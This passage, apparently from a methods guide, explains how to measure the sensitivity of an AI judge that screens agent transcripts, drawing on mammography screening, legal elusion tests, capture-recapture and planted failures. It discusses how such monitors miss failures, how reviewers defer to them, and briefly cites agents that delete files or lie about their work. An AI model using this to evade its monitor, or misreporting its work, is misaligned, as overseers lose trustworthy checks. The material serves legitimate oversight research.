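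Shrout and Newman also found that the value of a first pass depends on this relative cost. As a rough guide, Dunn and colleagues say that two phases are likely to be less efficient than one if the screen costs more than half as much as the full examination, and that the advantage of two phases grows as the condition gets rarer. *The 10/66 dementia research group* gives another rule of thumb, that one phase is more efficient if the screen's sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 1.6. For the judge in the example, the sum is 1.75.

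Newman, Shrout and Bland (1990) concluded that in some applications the modest efficiency gain from using two phases may not justify the extra complexity. In *The efficiency of two-phase designs in prevalence surveys of mental disorders*, they modelled such surveys and used data on 3,258 residents of Edmonton, Canada, to show how a first phase would have changed the efficiency of a real survey. Their objection is weaker for an evaluator whose judge costs little to run and whose reviewers also need to find the individual failures.

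### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have known since the 1980s that they can miss most of the relevant documents without noticing. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied searches in which two lawyers and two paralegals made 51 requests for information needed in a lawsuit, using a collection of about 350,000 pages. The lawyers wanted to find at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, reports that the searchers believed they had found more than 75%, but that sampling and blind evaluation showed they had found less than 20%.

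The searchers missed more than four relevant documents for every one they found, though they thought they had missed at most one for every three. They could see the documents their searches returned, but not the relevant ones that used different words. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, so few law firms could have checked their own searches this way.

Lawyers now use a check that takes less work, called an elusion test. When a review ends, they draw a random sample from the documents that nobody has selected as relevant and count the relevant ones. *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for Relativity, a widely used review program, describes how the software reports the elusion rate and its confidence interval, along with the estimated sensitivity and prevalence. The evaluator of the 10,000 transcripts does the same by examining 500 unrecalled ones.

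The usual way of stating sample size can make an elusion test look much more precise than it is. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives the example of a 95% confidence level with a 5% margin of error, which requires about 385 documents. The 5% refers to percentage points of the elusion rate, and five percentage points of the 9,350 unrecalled transcripts is 467, more than twice the number of failures in the whole collection. The actual margin is narrower when the elusion rate is low, but finding two failures among 385 transcripts would still be consistent with as many as about 175 missed ones.

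Pass marks based on the elusion rate have a similar problem. In the example, requiring a rate below 1% would still allow 93 missed failures, which is a sensitivity of only 63%. The parties to a lawsuit would do better to agree on a minimum sensitivity and a sample large enough to test it.

ACEDS also warns that an elusion sample alone can lead lawyers to overestimate a review's sensitivity. It recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have read, both those they marked relevant and those they rejected. Relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected are also misses, but a sample of unread documents cannot reveal them.

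### Rescreening cervical smears

In the United States, federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears that their technicians have read as negative. The sample must include some smears chosen at random and some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. The laboratory must finish rescreening these smears before it reports their results.

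Examining a random tenth of the unrecalled cases leaves most of the missed failures undetected. In the example, reviewers would read 935 unrecalled transcripts and find about four of the 40 missed failures, which would raise the sensitivity of the screen from 80% to 82%. They would find more by reading the 935 transcripts just below the recall threshold, but those alone would not show how many failures had lower scores.

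A routine check is more useful as a measurement, because its results can be combined across batches. After ten batches like the one in the example, reviewers would have found about 40 of 400 missed failures, and the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity would run from about 75% to 85%. One batch with the same 10% check would give an interval about three times as wide. Combining results makes sense only if the judge, the recall threshold and the kinds of failure stay much the same, so an evaluator should start a new count after changing the judge or the agent.

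When a sample combines random and high-risk cases, the two groups need separate weights. A laboratory that calculated one miss rate from all the rescreened smears would probably overestimate how many abnormal smears it had missed, because abnormalities are more common among the high-risk women. The same applies to an evaluator who examines a random sample of unrecalled transcripts and adds some that users have complained about.

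## Measuring misses by follow-up, a second screen or planted cases

Even after reviewers examine 500 randomly chosen unrecalled transcripts, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 97%. An evaluator can also wait for missed failures to come to light, compare the judge with a second screen, or plant known failures in the batch and count how many the judge flags. These methods require examining few or no unrecalled cases, but each relies on an assumption about unseen failures, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

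### Waiting for misses to appear

Breast-screening programmes count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. Doctors diagnose these cancers anyway and registries record them, so nobody has to re-examine the women with clear mammograms. The usual estimate of sensitivity is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

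Houssami and Hunter (2017) reviewed breast screening programmes around the world in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*. Most programmes that screened every two years had 8 to 21 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, or around 17–30% of all cancers in the women they screened.

The MASAI trial in Sweden used interval cancers to test whether software could take over some of radiologists' reading of mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist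 read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial did not test a screen like the one for transcripts, where nobody reads the unflagged cases.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
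| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether it did so without increasing missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the trial met this criterion.

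The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 41% of the time. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Many reports still presented the result as a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* makes the claim in its headline, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases".

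To have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant 12% reduction at the Swedish rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group. MASAI had about 53,000 in each. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a trial that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women. That could be about enough if the trial splits them evenly and counts interval cancers over the three years between English screens, because a longer interval produces more cancers to compare.

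The AI group's higher sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but only about a third of the difference came from having fewer interval cancers. The rest came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had the control group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

Those extra cancers show how follow-up can leave misses uncounted. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, yet after two years the AI group had 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 6.76. Some of the gap may be chance. If none of it is, the control group probably had about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 that double reading had missed and follow-up had not yet revealed. Counting them would lower the sensitivity of double reading from 74% to 63%.

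Some of these cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the calculated sensitivity without helping the women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers the extra cancers a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. If the control group's total catches up over the following years, the AI was mostly finding cancers earlier, but a lasting gap would suggest overdiagnosis.

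### Cancers that were not there to be missed

Follow-up can also count too many misses. A fast-growing tumour may start after the screen, or may have been too small to see at the time. To separate these cancers from real misses, radiologists go back to the earlier mammogram and look for signs of the tumour. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* gives the results for 1,012 interval cancers in Spain, by the time between the last mammogram and the diagnosis:

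| Time since last mammogram | Nothing visible earlier | Overlooked | Minor, nonspecific signs | Invisible on mammograms even at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 96 (35%) | 76 (28%) | 53 (19%) | 48 (18%) |
| 12–23 months | 322 (51%) | 139 (22%) | 105 (17%) | 60 (10%) |
| 24 months or more | 71 (63%) | 20 (18%) | 16 (14%) | 6 (5%) |
| All | 489 (48%) | 235 (23%) | 174 (17%) | 114 (11%) |

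Only about a quarter of the cancers were clear oversights, which agrees with Houssami and Hunter's estimate of 20–25%. The table also shows why the length of follow-up is hard to choose. Stopping after a year would have left out two-thirds of the oversights, but longer follow-up brings in a growing share of cancers that nobody could have seen.

The number of misses also depends on what is being assessed, so a tumour that mammograms cannot show counts as a miss for the test but not for the radiologist. If every cancer outside the first column of the table counts as a miss, the share of the table's cancers that were missed rises from 23% to 52%. *Budget Impact Analysis of Switching to Digital Mammography*, a simulation of a screening programme, used this broader definition and put the share at 57.5%.

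Radiologists who know that a woman developed cancer are more likely to see signs of it in her old mammogram. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study in which some readers knew they were reviewing interval cancers, while others came across the same mammograms in their routine work without being told. The informed readers judged more of the mammograms suspicious.

Mixing in normal mammograms only partly solves this. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, gave three Swiss and German radiologists the screening mammograms of women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. Of the 119 cancers analysed, the radiologists classified 37 (31%) as potentially missed and saw nothing that warranted further examination in almost all of the others. But a third of those others had looked suspicious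 enough for at least one radiologist to send them to a joint discussion. In the programme's routine work, only about 10% of mammograms go to joint discussion. Having three readers instead of two accounts for some of the difference, but the radiologists were probably also more suspicious than usual.

The Swiss study also shows that follow-up measures misses by the whole screen, including the individual examination. The programme had investigated 15 of the 37 potentially missed cancers at the time, some with biopsies, and had cleared the women.

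A tumour can be present even when the mammogram looks clear on review. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial in Sweden, which offered a second test to women with clear mammograms whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,315 participants to have an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that after 27 months, interval cancers, larger invasive tumours or cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes had occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 17 women and three women respectively, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the MRI scans almost certainly found tumours that had been present when radiologists cleared the mammograms.

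### Misses that surface at the next screen

Counting only interval cancers leaves out missed cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screen finds them. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* cites reviews of old mammograms in Norway, in which radiologists judged that screening had missed 24% of interval cancers and 22% of the cancers found at the following screen. It applies these shares to one group in a Norwegian trial. Screening had found 87 cancers in that group, and there were later 29 interval cancers and 101 cancers found at the next screen.

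| What counts as a miss | Number of misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 29 | 75% |
| Interval cancers that radiologists judged to be missed | about 7 | 93% |
| The same, plus missed cancers found at the next screen | about 29 | 75% |

About three times as many misses were found at the next screen as between screens. The usual measure gives the same sensitivity as the most complete count, but only because its two errors happen to cancel out. The count of 22 misses from the next screen may also be too high, because that screen used a newer type of mammography that could have found more cancers.

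Another approach divides the number of interval cancers by the number of cancers expected without screening. *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography* gives this ratio for an Italian programme. Among women aged 50 to 59, interval cancers were 17% of the expected number in the first year after a clear screen and 45% in the second. Among women aged 60 to 69, they were 9% and 17%. The measure does not count cancers found at screening, so harmless ones found there do not affect it. But it requires an estimate of how common cancer would be without screening, which Houssami and Hunter note may no longer be feasible where most women attend.

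The same errors can arise with transcripts. If users notice and report only 10 of the 40 missed file deletions, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 160/170, or 94%. But a user may also report a file that the agent deleted in a later session, so an evaluator should check each report against the original transcript. Even with this check, follow-up can count only the failures that someone notices.

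### Comparing two screens

A second screen can reveal failures that the first one missed. If the two screens err independently, you can also use the overlap between the failures they find to estimate how many both missed. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

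Suppose that a first judge finds a failures, a second finds b, and m of these are the same. Reviewers have examined everything that either judge flagged, so all of these are true failures. If the judges err independently, the first judge should find the same share of the second judge's failures as of all N failures:

m/b = a/N

so the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

The estimated number missed by both is N minus the number found by at least one, which simplifies to

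(found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

In the running example, the first judge finds 160 of the 200 failures. Suppose that a second judge finds 150. If they share 120, the estimated total is 160 × 150 / 120 = 200, which is correct. The estimate changes if the overlap is smaller or larger:

| Failures found by both | Found by at least one | Actually missed by both | Estimated missed by both |
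|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 200 | 0 | 18 |
| 120 | 190 | 10 | 10 |
| 130 | 180 | 20 | 5 |
| 140 | 170 | 30 | 1 |
| 150 | 160 | 40 | 0 |

As the overlap grows, the judges together miss more failures, but the estimate falls. So judges that tend to catch the same failures make the screen look better than it is. Judges that specialise in different kinds of failure have the opposite effect, as the top row shows.

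The usual margin of error does not reflect this underestimate. When the judges are independent, the standard error is about four failures, compared with 27 for examining 500 unrecalled transcripts. With an overlap of 140, it drops to about one, so the evaluator would confidently report a total of about 171 failures when the true number is 200.

Goldberg and Wittes applied capture-recapture to medical screening in 1978. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) lists their method among those for two tests. The method assumes that there are no false positives, which is reasonable if doctors fully examine everyone who tests positive, and that the tests err independently. It estimates three unknowns, the number of people with the disease and the sensitivity of each test, from three counts: people found by both tests, by the first only and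 by the second only. Because there are as many unknowns as counts, the method always gives an answer, but the counts cannot show whether the tests are independent.

Two screens' errors often aren't independent. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* studied mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newest version of the AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. If the AI and the radiologists erred independently, these shares would be similar. Suppose that radiologists find 75 of 100 cancers, and the AI flags 93.5% of those and 44.5% of the other 25. Capture-recapture would then estimate that the two together missed about one cancer, when they had missed 14. Some interval cancers were not visible at the time of the screen, so the true dependence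 is probably weaker. AI judges can also make the same errors as each other, especially if they are similar models.

### Allowing for shared errors

Two screens can overlap too much simply because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose that 160 of the 200 failures are blatant and 40 are subtle, and that the two judges are independent within each group:

| Kind of failure | True number | First judge finds | Second judge finds | Found by both | Estimated total |
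|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 160 | 152 | 140 | 133 | 160 |
| Subtle | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| All together | 200 | 160 | 150 | 135 | 178 |

The combined calculation gives an estimate of about three failures missed by both judges, but the true number is 25. Calculating each group separately gives the correct number, and the evaluator only needs to classify the failures that reviewers confirmed. However, the estimate for subtle failures depends on just two that both judges found. If both had happened to find only one, the estimate would be 80, and with three it would be 27. Some subtle failures may also be harder to find than others, so the judges' results may still be somewhat dependent within each group.

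Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture–recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, use the false alarms as well. Their estimators allow the two tests to be related, as long as the relationship takes the same form among people with and without the disease. They found these estimators more accurate than the conventional ones in several screening studies where doctors had examined everyone.

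In a simplified version, suppose that two judges both flag the same 140 failures. Each also flags 490 sound transcripts, including 198 that the other flags too. If the judges were independent, we would expect about one failure and 431 sound transcripts to be flagged by neither, or 432 in all. In fact, 9,048 transcripts are flagged by neither, about 21 times as many, so the judges are not independent. If the relationship between their flags (measured by the odds ratio) is the same for failures and sound transcripts, the estimate of missed failures should also be 21 times as large. This raises it from 1.4 to 30, the correct number in this example.

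But the correction depends heavily on how many false alarms the judges share. If they shared only 100, the estimate would be eight missed failures, and if they shared 300, it would be 107. Two judges who are misled by the same harmless behaviour will not necessarily overlook the same failures. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* handles related tests differently, by combining the counts with prior assumptions about the unknown quantities.

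Walter and Irwig show that three tests can be enough to estimate every error rate without any definitive examination, if the tests are independent. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, which give seven independent counts for seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. In their example, three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The estimated sensitivities were 76%, 64% and 75%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points.

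If some men had thickening too faint for any radiologist to see, this method would count them as healthy and overestimate all three sensitivities. Walter and Irwig note that the results are consistent with two radiologists making the same errors. With a fourth test there are more counts than unknowns, so the evaluator can check whether the data fit the assumption that the tests err independently.

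The estimate still depends on the choice of model when there are more sources. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture* combined a cancer registry, records of hospital meetings and a screening programme, which together listed 787 breast cancers. A model in which the three sources differed in completeness estimated that three more cancers were unlisted, for a total of 790. A model in which some cancers were harder to find than others estimated 27 unlisted cancers, for a total of 814. The data strongly favoured the first model, but a model that fits the listed cancers well can still be wrong about the unlisted ones.

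Sometimes a list of known cases provides an outside check. *Where Have All the Interactions Gone?* used capture-recapture to estimate the share of true protein interactions that laboratory screens detect. The estimates were 16% for yeast and 10% for flies. Comparing the screens with interactions already reported in the scientific literature gave ranges of 15–20% for yeast and 6–26% for flies. This agreement is encouraging, although the known interactions may not be typical of the unknown ones.

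### Planting known failures

If no suitable list of known cases exists, an evaluator can plant some. Airport X-ray machines can add pictures of weapons to images of real bags and record whether the screener notices them. Software developers sometimes insert bugs on purpose before testing begins, which is called fault seeding. If testers find half of the planted bugs, the developers assume they have also found about half of the natural ones.

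For transcripts, the evaluator adds known failures to the batch and counts how many the judge flags. The estimated number of natural failures is

natural failures found × planted failures / planted failures flagged

Suppose the judge flags 80 of 100 planted failures. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 87%. If 160 natural failures have been found, the estimated total is 200, and the number missed is probably between 23 and 66. That range is much narrower than the 5 to 135 from examining 500 unrecalled transcripts, and it requires no extra reading. The evaluator can also test the reviewers by leaving the flagged planted failures in their queue without telling them.

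This assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a planted failure as a natural one. If the planted failures are easier to spot and the judge flags 95 of them, the evaluator will estimate that the judge missed eight natural failures instead of 40. If they are harder and the judge flags only 60, the estimate will be 107.

An excerpt from the National Academies gives some old figures for how often people found artificial lumps in breast models. Physicians found 87% of lumps one centimetre across. In studies with lumps of similar size, nurses found 65% and untrained women 55%. In a large screening project, the estimated sensitivity of physical examination was 45%. The artificial lumps may have been easier to find, but we can't conclude that artificial lumps are always easier to find than real ones of the same size, because real tumours vary in size and the people searching the models may have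 been more attentive than examiners doing routine work.

Planting real failures from earlier screens can also mislead, because screens tend to find the easy ones. In the Norwegian mammograms, the share of screen-detected cancers that received the AI's highest score rose from 87.1% with the older version to 93.5% with the newer one. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. An evaluator who had planted only screen-detected cancers would have concluded that the new version missed half as many cancers, and would not have seen that it was no better at finding those radiologists had missed. Planting only known misses makes a screen look worse than it is.

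An evaluator can partly test whether planted failures resemble natural ones by comparing the judge's scores for the flagged failures of each kind. In the running example, the natural failures that reviewers confirmed average about 2.8. If the planted failures were so blatant that the judge flagged 97% of them, the flagged ones would average about 3.6. With 100 planted failures, that difference would be obvious. Reviewers can also try to tell planted failures from natural ones. If they succeed much more often than they would by chance, the judge may be reacting to the same clues.

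Neither test can show that planted failures resemble the natural failures that the judge missed. The planted failures could match the flagged natural ones perfectly while the judge overlooks a kind of failure that the evaluator never thought to plant. A random sample of unrecalled transcripts can expose this, even if it is too small to give a precise estimate. A sample of 500 would contain two or more missed failures only about 7% of the time if the judge had missed eight in total, but about 64% of the time if it had missed 40. If the planted cases implied only eight misses, finding two failures in the sample would be a good reason to distrust them.

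## When the individual examination is wrong

Every count of missed failures depends on reviewers deciding which transcripts are failures. Reviewers sometimes overlook failures and sometimes report failures in sound transcripts, but most of the calculations so far have treated their decisions as correct. When an evaluator estimates how many failures the judge missed, false reports distort the estimate far more than overlooked failures do, because nearly all the unrecalled transcripts are sound.

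The random sample of 500 unrecalled transcripts contains about two real failures. A reviewer with a specificity of 99% will wrongly report about five of the others as failures, so the evaluator will count seven and estimate about 133 missed failures instead of 40. Seven failures in 500 transcripts gives a 95% interval of about 50 to 270 missed failures, which excludes the true number. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too high.

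| Reviewer's specificity | False failures in the sample | Estimated missed failures | Judge's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 49 | 76% |
| 99.5% | 2.5 | 87 | 65% |
| 99% | 5 | 133 | 55% |
| 98% | 10 | 226 | 43% |
| 95% | 25 | 506 | 27% |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every real failure. Each percentage point of specificity they lose adds 93 missed failures to the estimate, while each point of sensitivity they lose removes only 0.4. If reviewers overlook the same share of flagged and unflagged failures, the estimate of the judge's sensitivity doesn't change. For example, reviewers who recognise 80% of all failures confirm 128 of the 160 flagged ones and would find 32 of the 40 unflagged ones. The judge's estimated sensitivity is then 128 out of 160, which matches its true sensitivity of 80%. The estimate is too high if unflagged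 failures are harder to recognise. If reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged failures but only half of the unflagged ones, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 88%.

For false reports to inflate the estimate by no more than 10%, a reviewer must wrongly report at most about one in 2,300 sound transcripts. To confirm this accuracy, the reviewer would have to judge about 7,000 transcripts known to be sound without making a mistake. An evaluator could instead subtract the expected number of false reports, but that also requires knowing the specificity precisely. In this sample, which contains only two real failures, the expected number is 2.5 at a specificity of 99.5% and 7.5 at 98.5%.

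### How often expert readers err

A specificity of 99% is a realistic or even optimistic assumption. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes a study of chest X-rays from about 1,200 people in a Veterans' Administration institution. Each person had four X-rays in different formats, and five experts independently read all of them for signs of tuberculosis. Although the experts had agreed on a method beforehand, one called 56 of the 1,256 standard large films positive and another called 100 positive.

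Two or three months later, the experts read the standard films again. On his first reading, one expert had missed 22% of the films he called positive on his second. When he read the other formats, he had missed 24–30% of the cases he called positive on standard film. Anyone who treated his verdicts as correct would have blamed the other formats for errors that were largely his own.

Yerushalmy then pooled the 20 first readings of each person. He counted 62 people as positive because most of their readings were positive. All 20 readings were positive for 21 of them, and for the other 41, an average of 27.6% of readings missed the disease. Another 171 people had between one and five positive readings. If everyone with five or fewer was free of signs of tuberculosis, about 1.3% of their readings were false alarms, a specificity of 98.7%.

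Yerushalmy noted that false positives partly compensate for misses when the aim is only to count cases. A typical reading of his whole group would miss about 11 of the 62 positives and add about 15 false ones, so the errors roughly balance. But about 5% of the people in his study were positive, compared with 0.4% of the unrecalled transcripts. In the sample of 500, a reader with the same error rates would on average miss fewer than one of the two real failures and add six false ones.

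*Radiologic errors past present and future* (Berlin, 2014) recounts research by Garland, who found that experienced radiologists missed 30% of positive chest films and wrongly reported 2% of negative ones as positive. They also contradicted their own earlier readings 20% of the time. If reviewers wrongly reported 2% of sound transcripts as failures, a judge that catches 80% of failures would appear to catch fewer than half.

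### Second readings

The correction that takes the least work is to have a second reviewer examine the transcripts in the sample that the first reviewer reported as failures, which adds about seven examinations. If the second reviewer also has a specificity of 99% and makes errors independently of the first, the expected number of false failures falls from five to 0.05. But if half of the false failures would mislead both reviewers, 2.5 remain, and the estimate is still about 87 missed failures.

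Such shared errors are likely on borderline cases. *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis* (2026) compared three experienced readers on 576 chest films of gold miners. The readers largely agreed on normal films and advanced lung disease, and disagreed mostly about early disease. The second reviewer should therefore do more than repeat the first examination, for instance by checking the agent's log or asking the user what permission the agent had.

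Requiring two reviewers to agree also misses some real failures. If each independently recognises 90% of failures, both recognise 81%. The evaluator should apply the same rule to the flagged transcripts, so that the loss affects both groups and largely cancels out in the estimate of the judge's sensitivity.

Having two people read all 500 transcripts, with a third settling disagreements, would take about 1,010 examinations. It would raise the reviewers' sensitivity from 90% to 97%, but would add only about three missed failures to the estimate. Examining more unrecalled transcripts would be a better use of the money.

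Finding cases requires a different rule. Yerushalmy's *Problems in Radiological Interpretation* (1949) recommended that two competent readers independently interpret every small-format screening film. Recalling everyone whose film either reader finds suspicious catches more disease, and further tests can rule out the false alarms. The same rule would be wrong for the sample of 500 because it would nearly double the number of false failures, to ten.

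The way a panel combines its verdicts can considerably change how many cases it finds. *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study* reports two ways of classifying the same 9,723 images. The panel found the type of pneumonia under study in 16.6% of images when the second arbitrator's readings were left out. Including them raised the share to 21.3%, a difference of 455 images. An evaluator should choose the rule for combining verdicts before seeing the results.

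### Searching for rare failures

Reviewers may also become less likely to recognise failures when failures are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the results:

| Share of images containing the target | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
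| 1% | 30% |

Later experiments have found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from practising professionals. Over nine months, the researchers slipped mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

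Part of the difference may come from the setting, because the second reading was done in a laboratory and could not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the result, because they expected radiologists to take more care with apparently real patients. They could not have completely separated the effect of the setting from that of prevalence, because radiologists would notice if half of their routine mammograms showed cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal cases.

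In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that the rarity of targets made people much less willing to report one but did not reliably affect their ability to tell targets from other objects. The average size of the effect is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

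The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort cases into categories. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people broadened a category as its examples became rarer. Reviewing transcripts resembles sorting at least as much as visual search, and reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. After hundreds of transcripts without failures, a reviewer might overlook a real failure or start reporting trivial lapses as failures.

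If reviewers missed 12% of the flagged failures and 30% of the unrecalled ones, as in the mammography experiment, the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 83% instead of 80%. A fall in their specificity from 100% to just 99.5% would distort the estimate more, making the judge's sensitivity appear to be 65%.

Some of the obvious remedies for rarity have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Planting targets worked better. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images, and they found more of these when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. For about half of the students, all of the added trials contained a T, and for the rest, half of the added trials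 did. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, planting one kind did little to help people find the other, so planted file deletions may not help reviewers notice an agent that lies about its work.

Planting targets can also make people too ready to report one. False alarms stayed rare in the students' experiment, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they rose in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, who used bursts of common targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

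### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict

Reviewers usually know that the judge flagged a transcript, and often see its reasons. This knowledge can change their verdicts. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label quotations from community discussions by theme, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The workers' labels included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when the workers hadn't seen them, and 81–87% when they had.

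The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels using F1, which combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. The same GPT-4 output scored an average of 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about each set.

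These labels were difficult and subjective, and some of the suggestions may have been better than the workers' own judgment. Experiments with known answers show more clearly whether suggestions help or harm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts did worse than they did without AI help when they saw an incorrect AI verdict with its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two contrasting AI outputs seemed to reduce the problem.

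In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. So giving reviewers time to check a verdict may not be enough.

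Experience only partly protects examiners from being misled by incorrect suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. An incorrect suggestion reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures may not apply to a real system.

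None of these experiments used agent transcripts, but reviewers who deferred to the judge would confirm some of its false alarms and overlook some of the failures it had passed, making it look more accurate than it is. Suppose they accept 98 of the 490 false alarms and recognise only half of the missed failures. The evaluator would then count 258 flagged failures and estimate 20 missed ones, so the judge's apparent sensitivity would be 93%. The share of flagged transcripts counted as failures would also rise from 25% to 40%.

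Using another AI model as the examiner does not avoid the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim about an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

### A review queue without labels

An evaluator can prevent this deference by mixing flagged and unrecalled transcripts in random order and removing the judge's scores, verdicts and reasons. Reviewers then have to apply the same standard to both groups. Mixing also makes failures more common in the queue. The 650 flagged and 500 unrecalled transcripts together contain about 162 failures (14%), whereas failures would make up only 0.4% of a separate queue of unrecalled transcripts.

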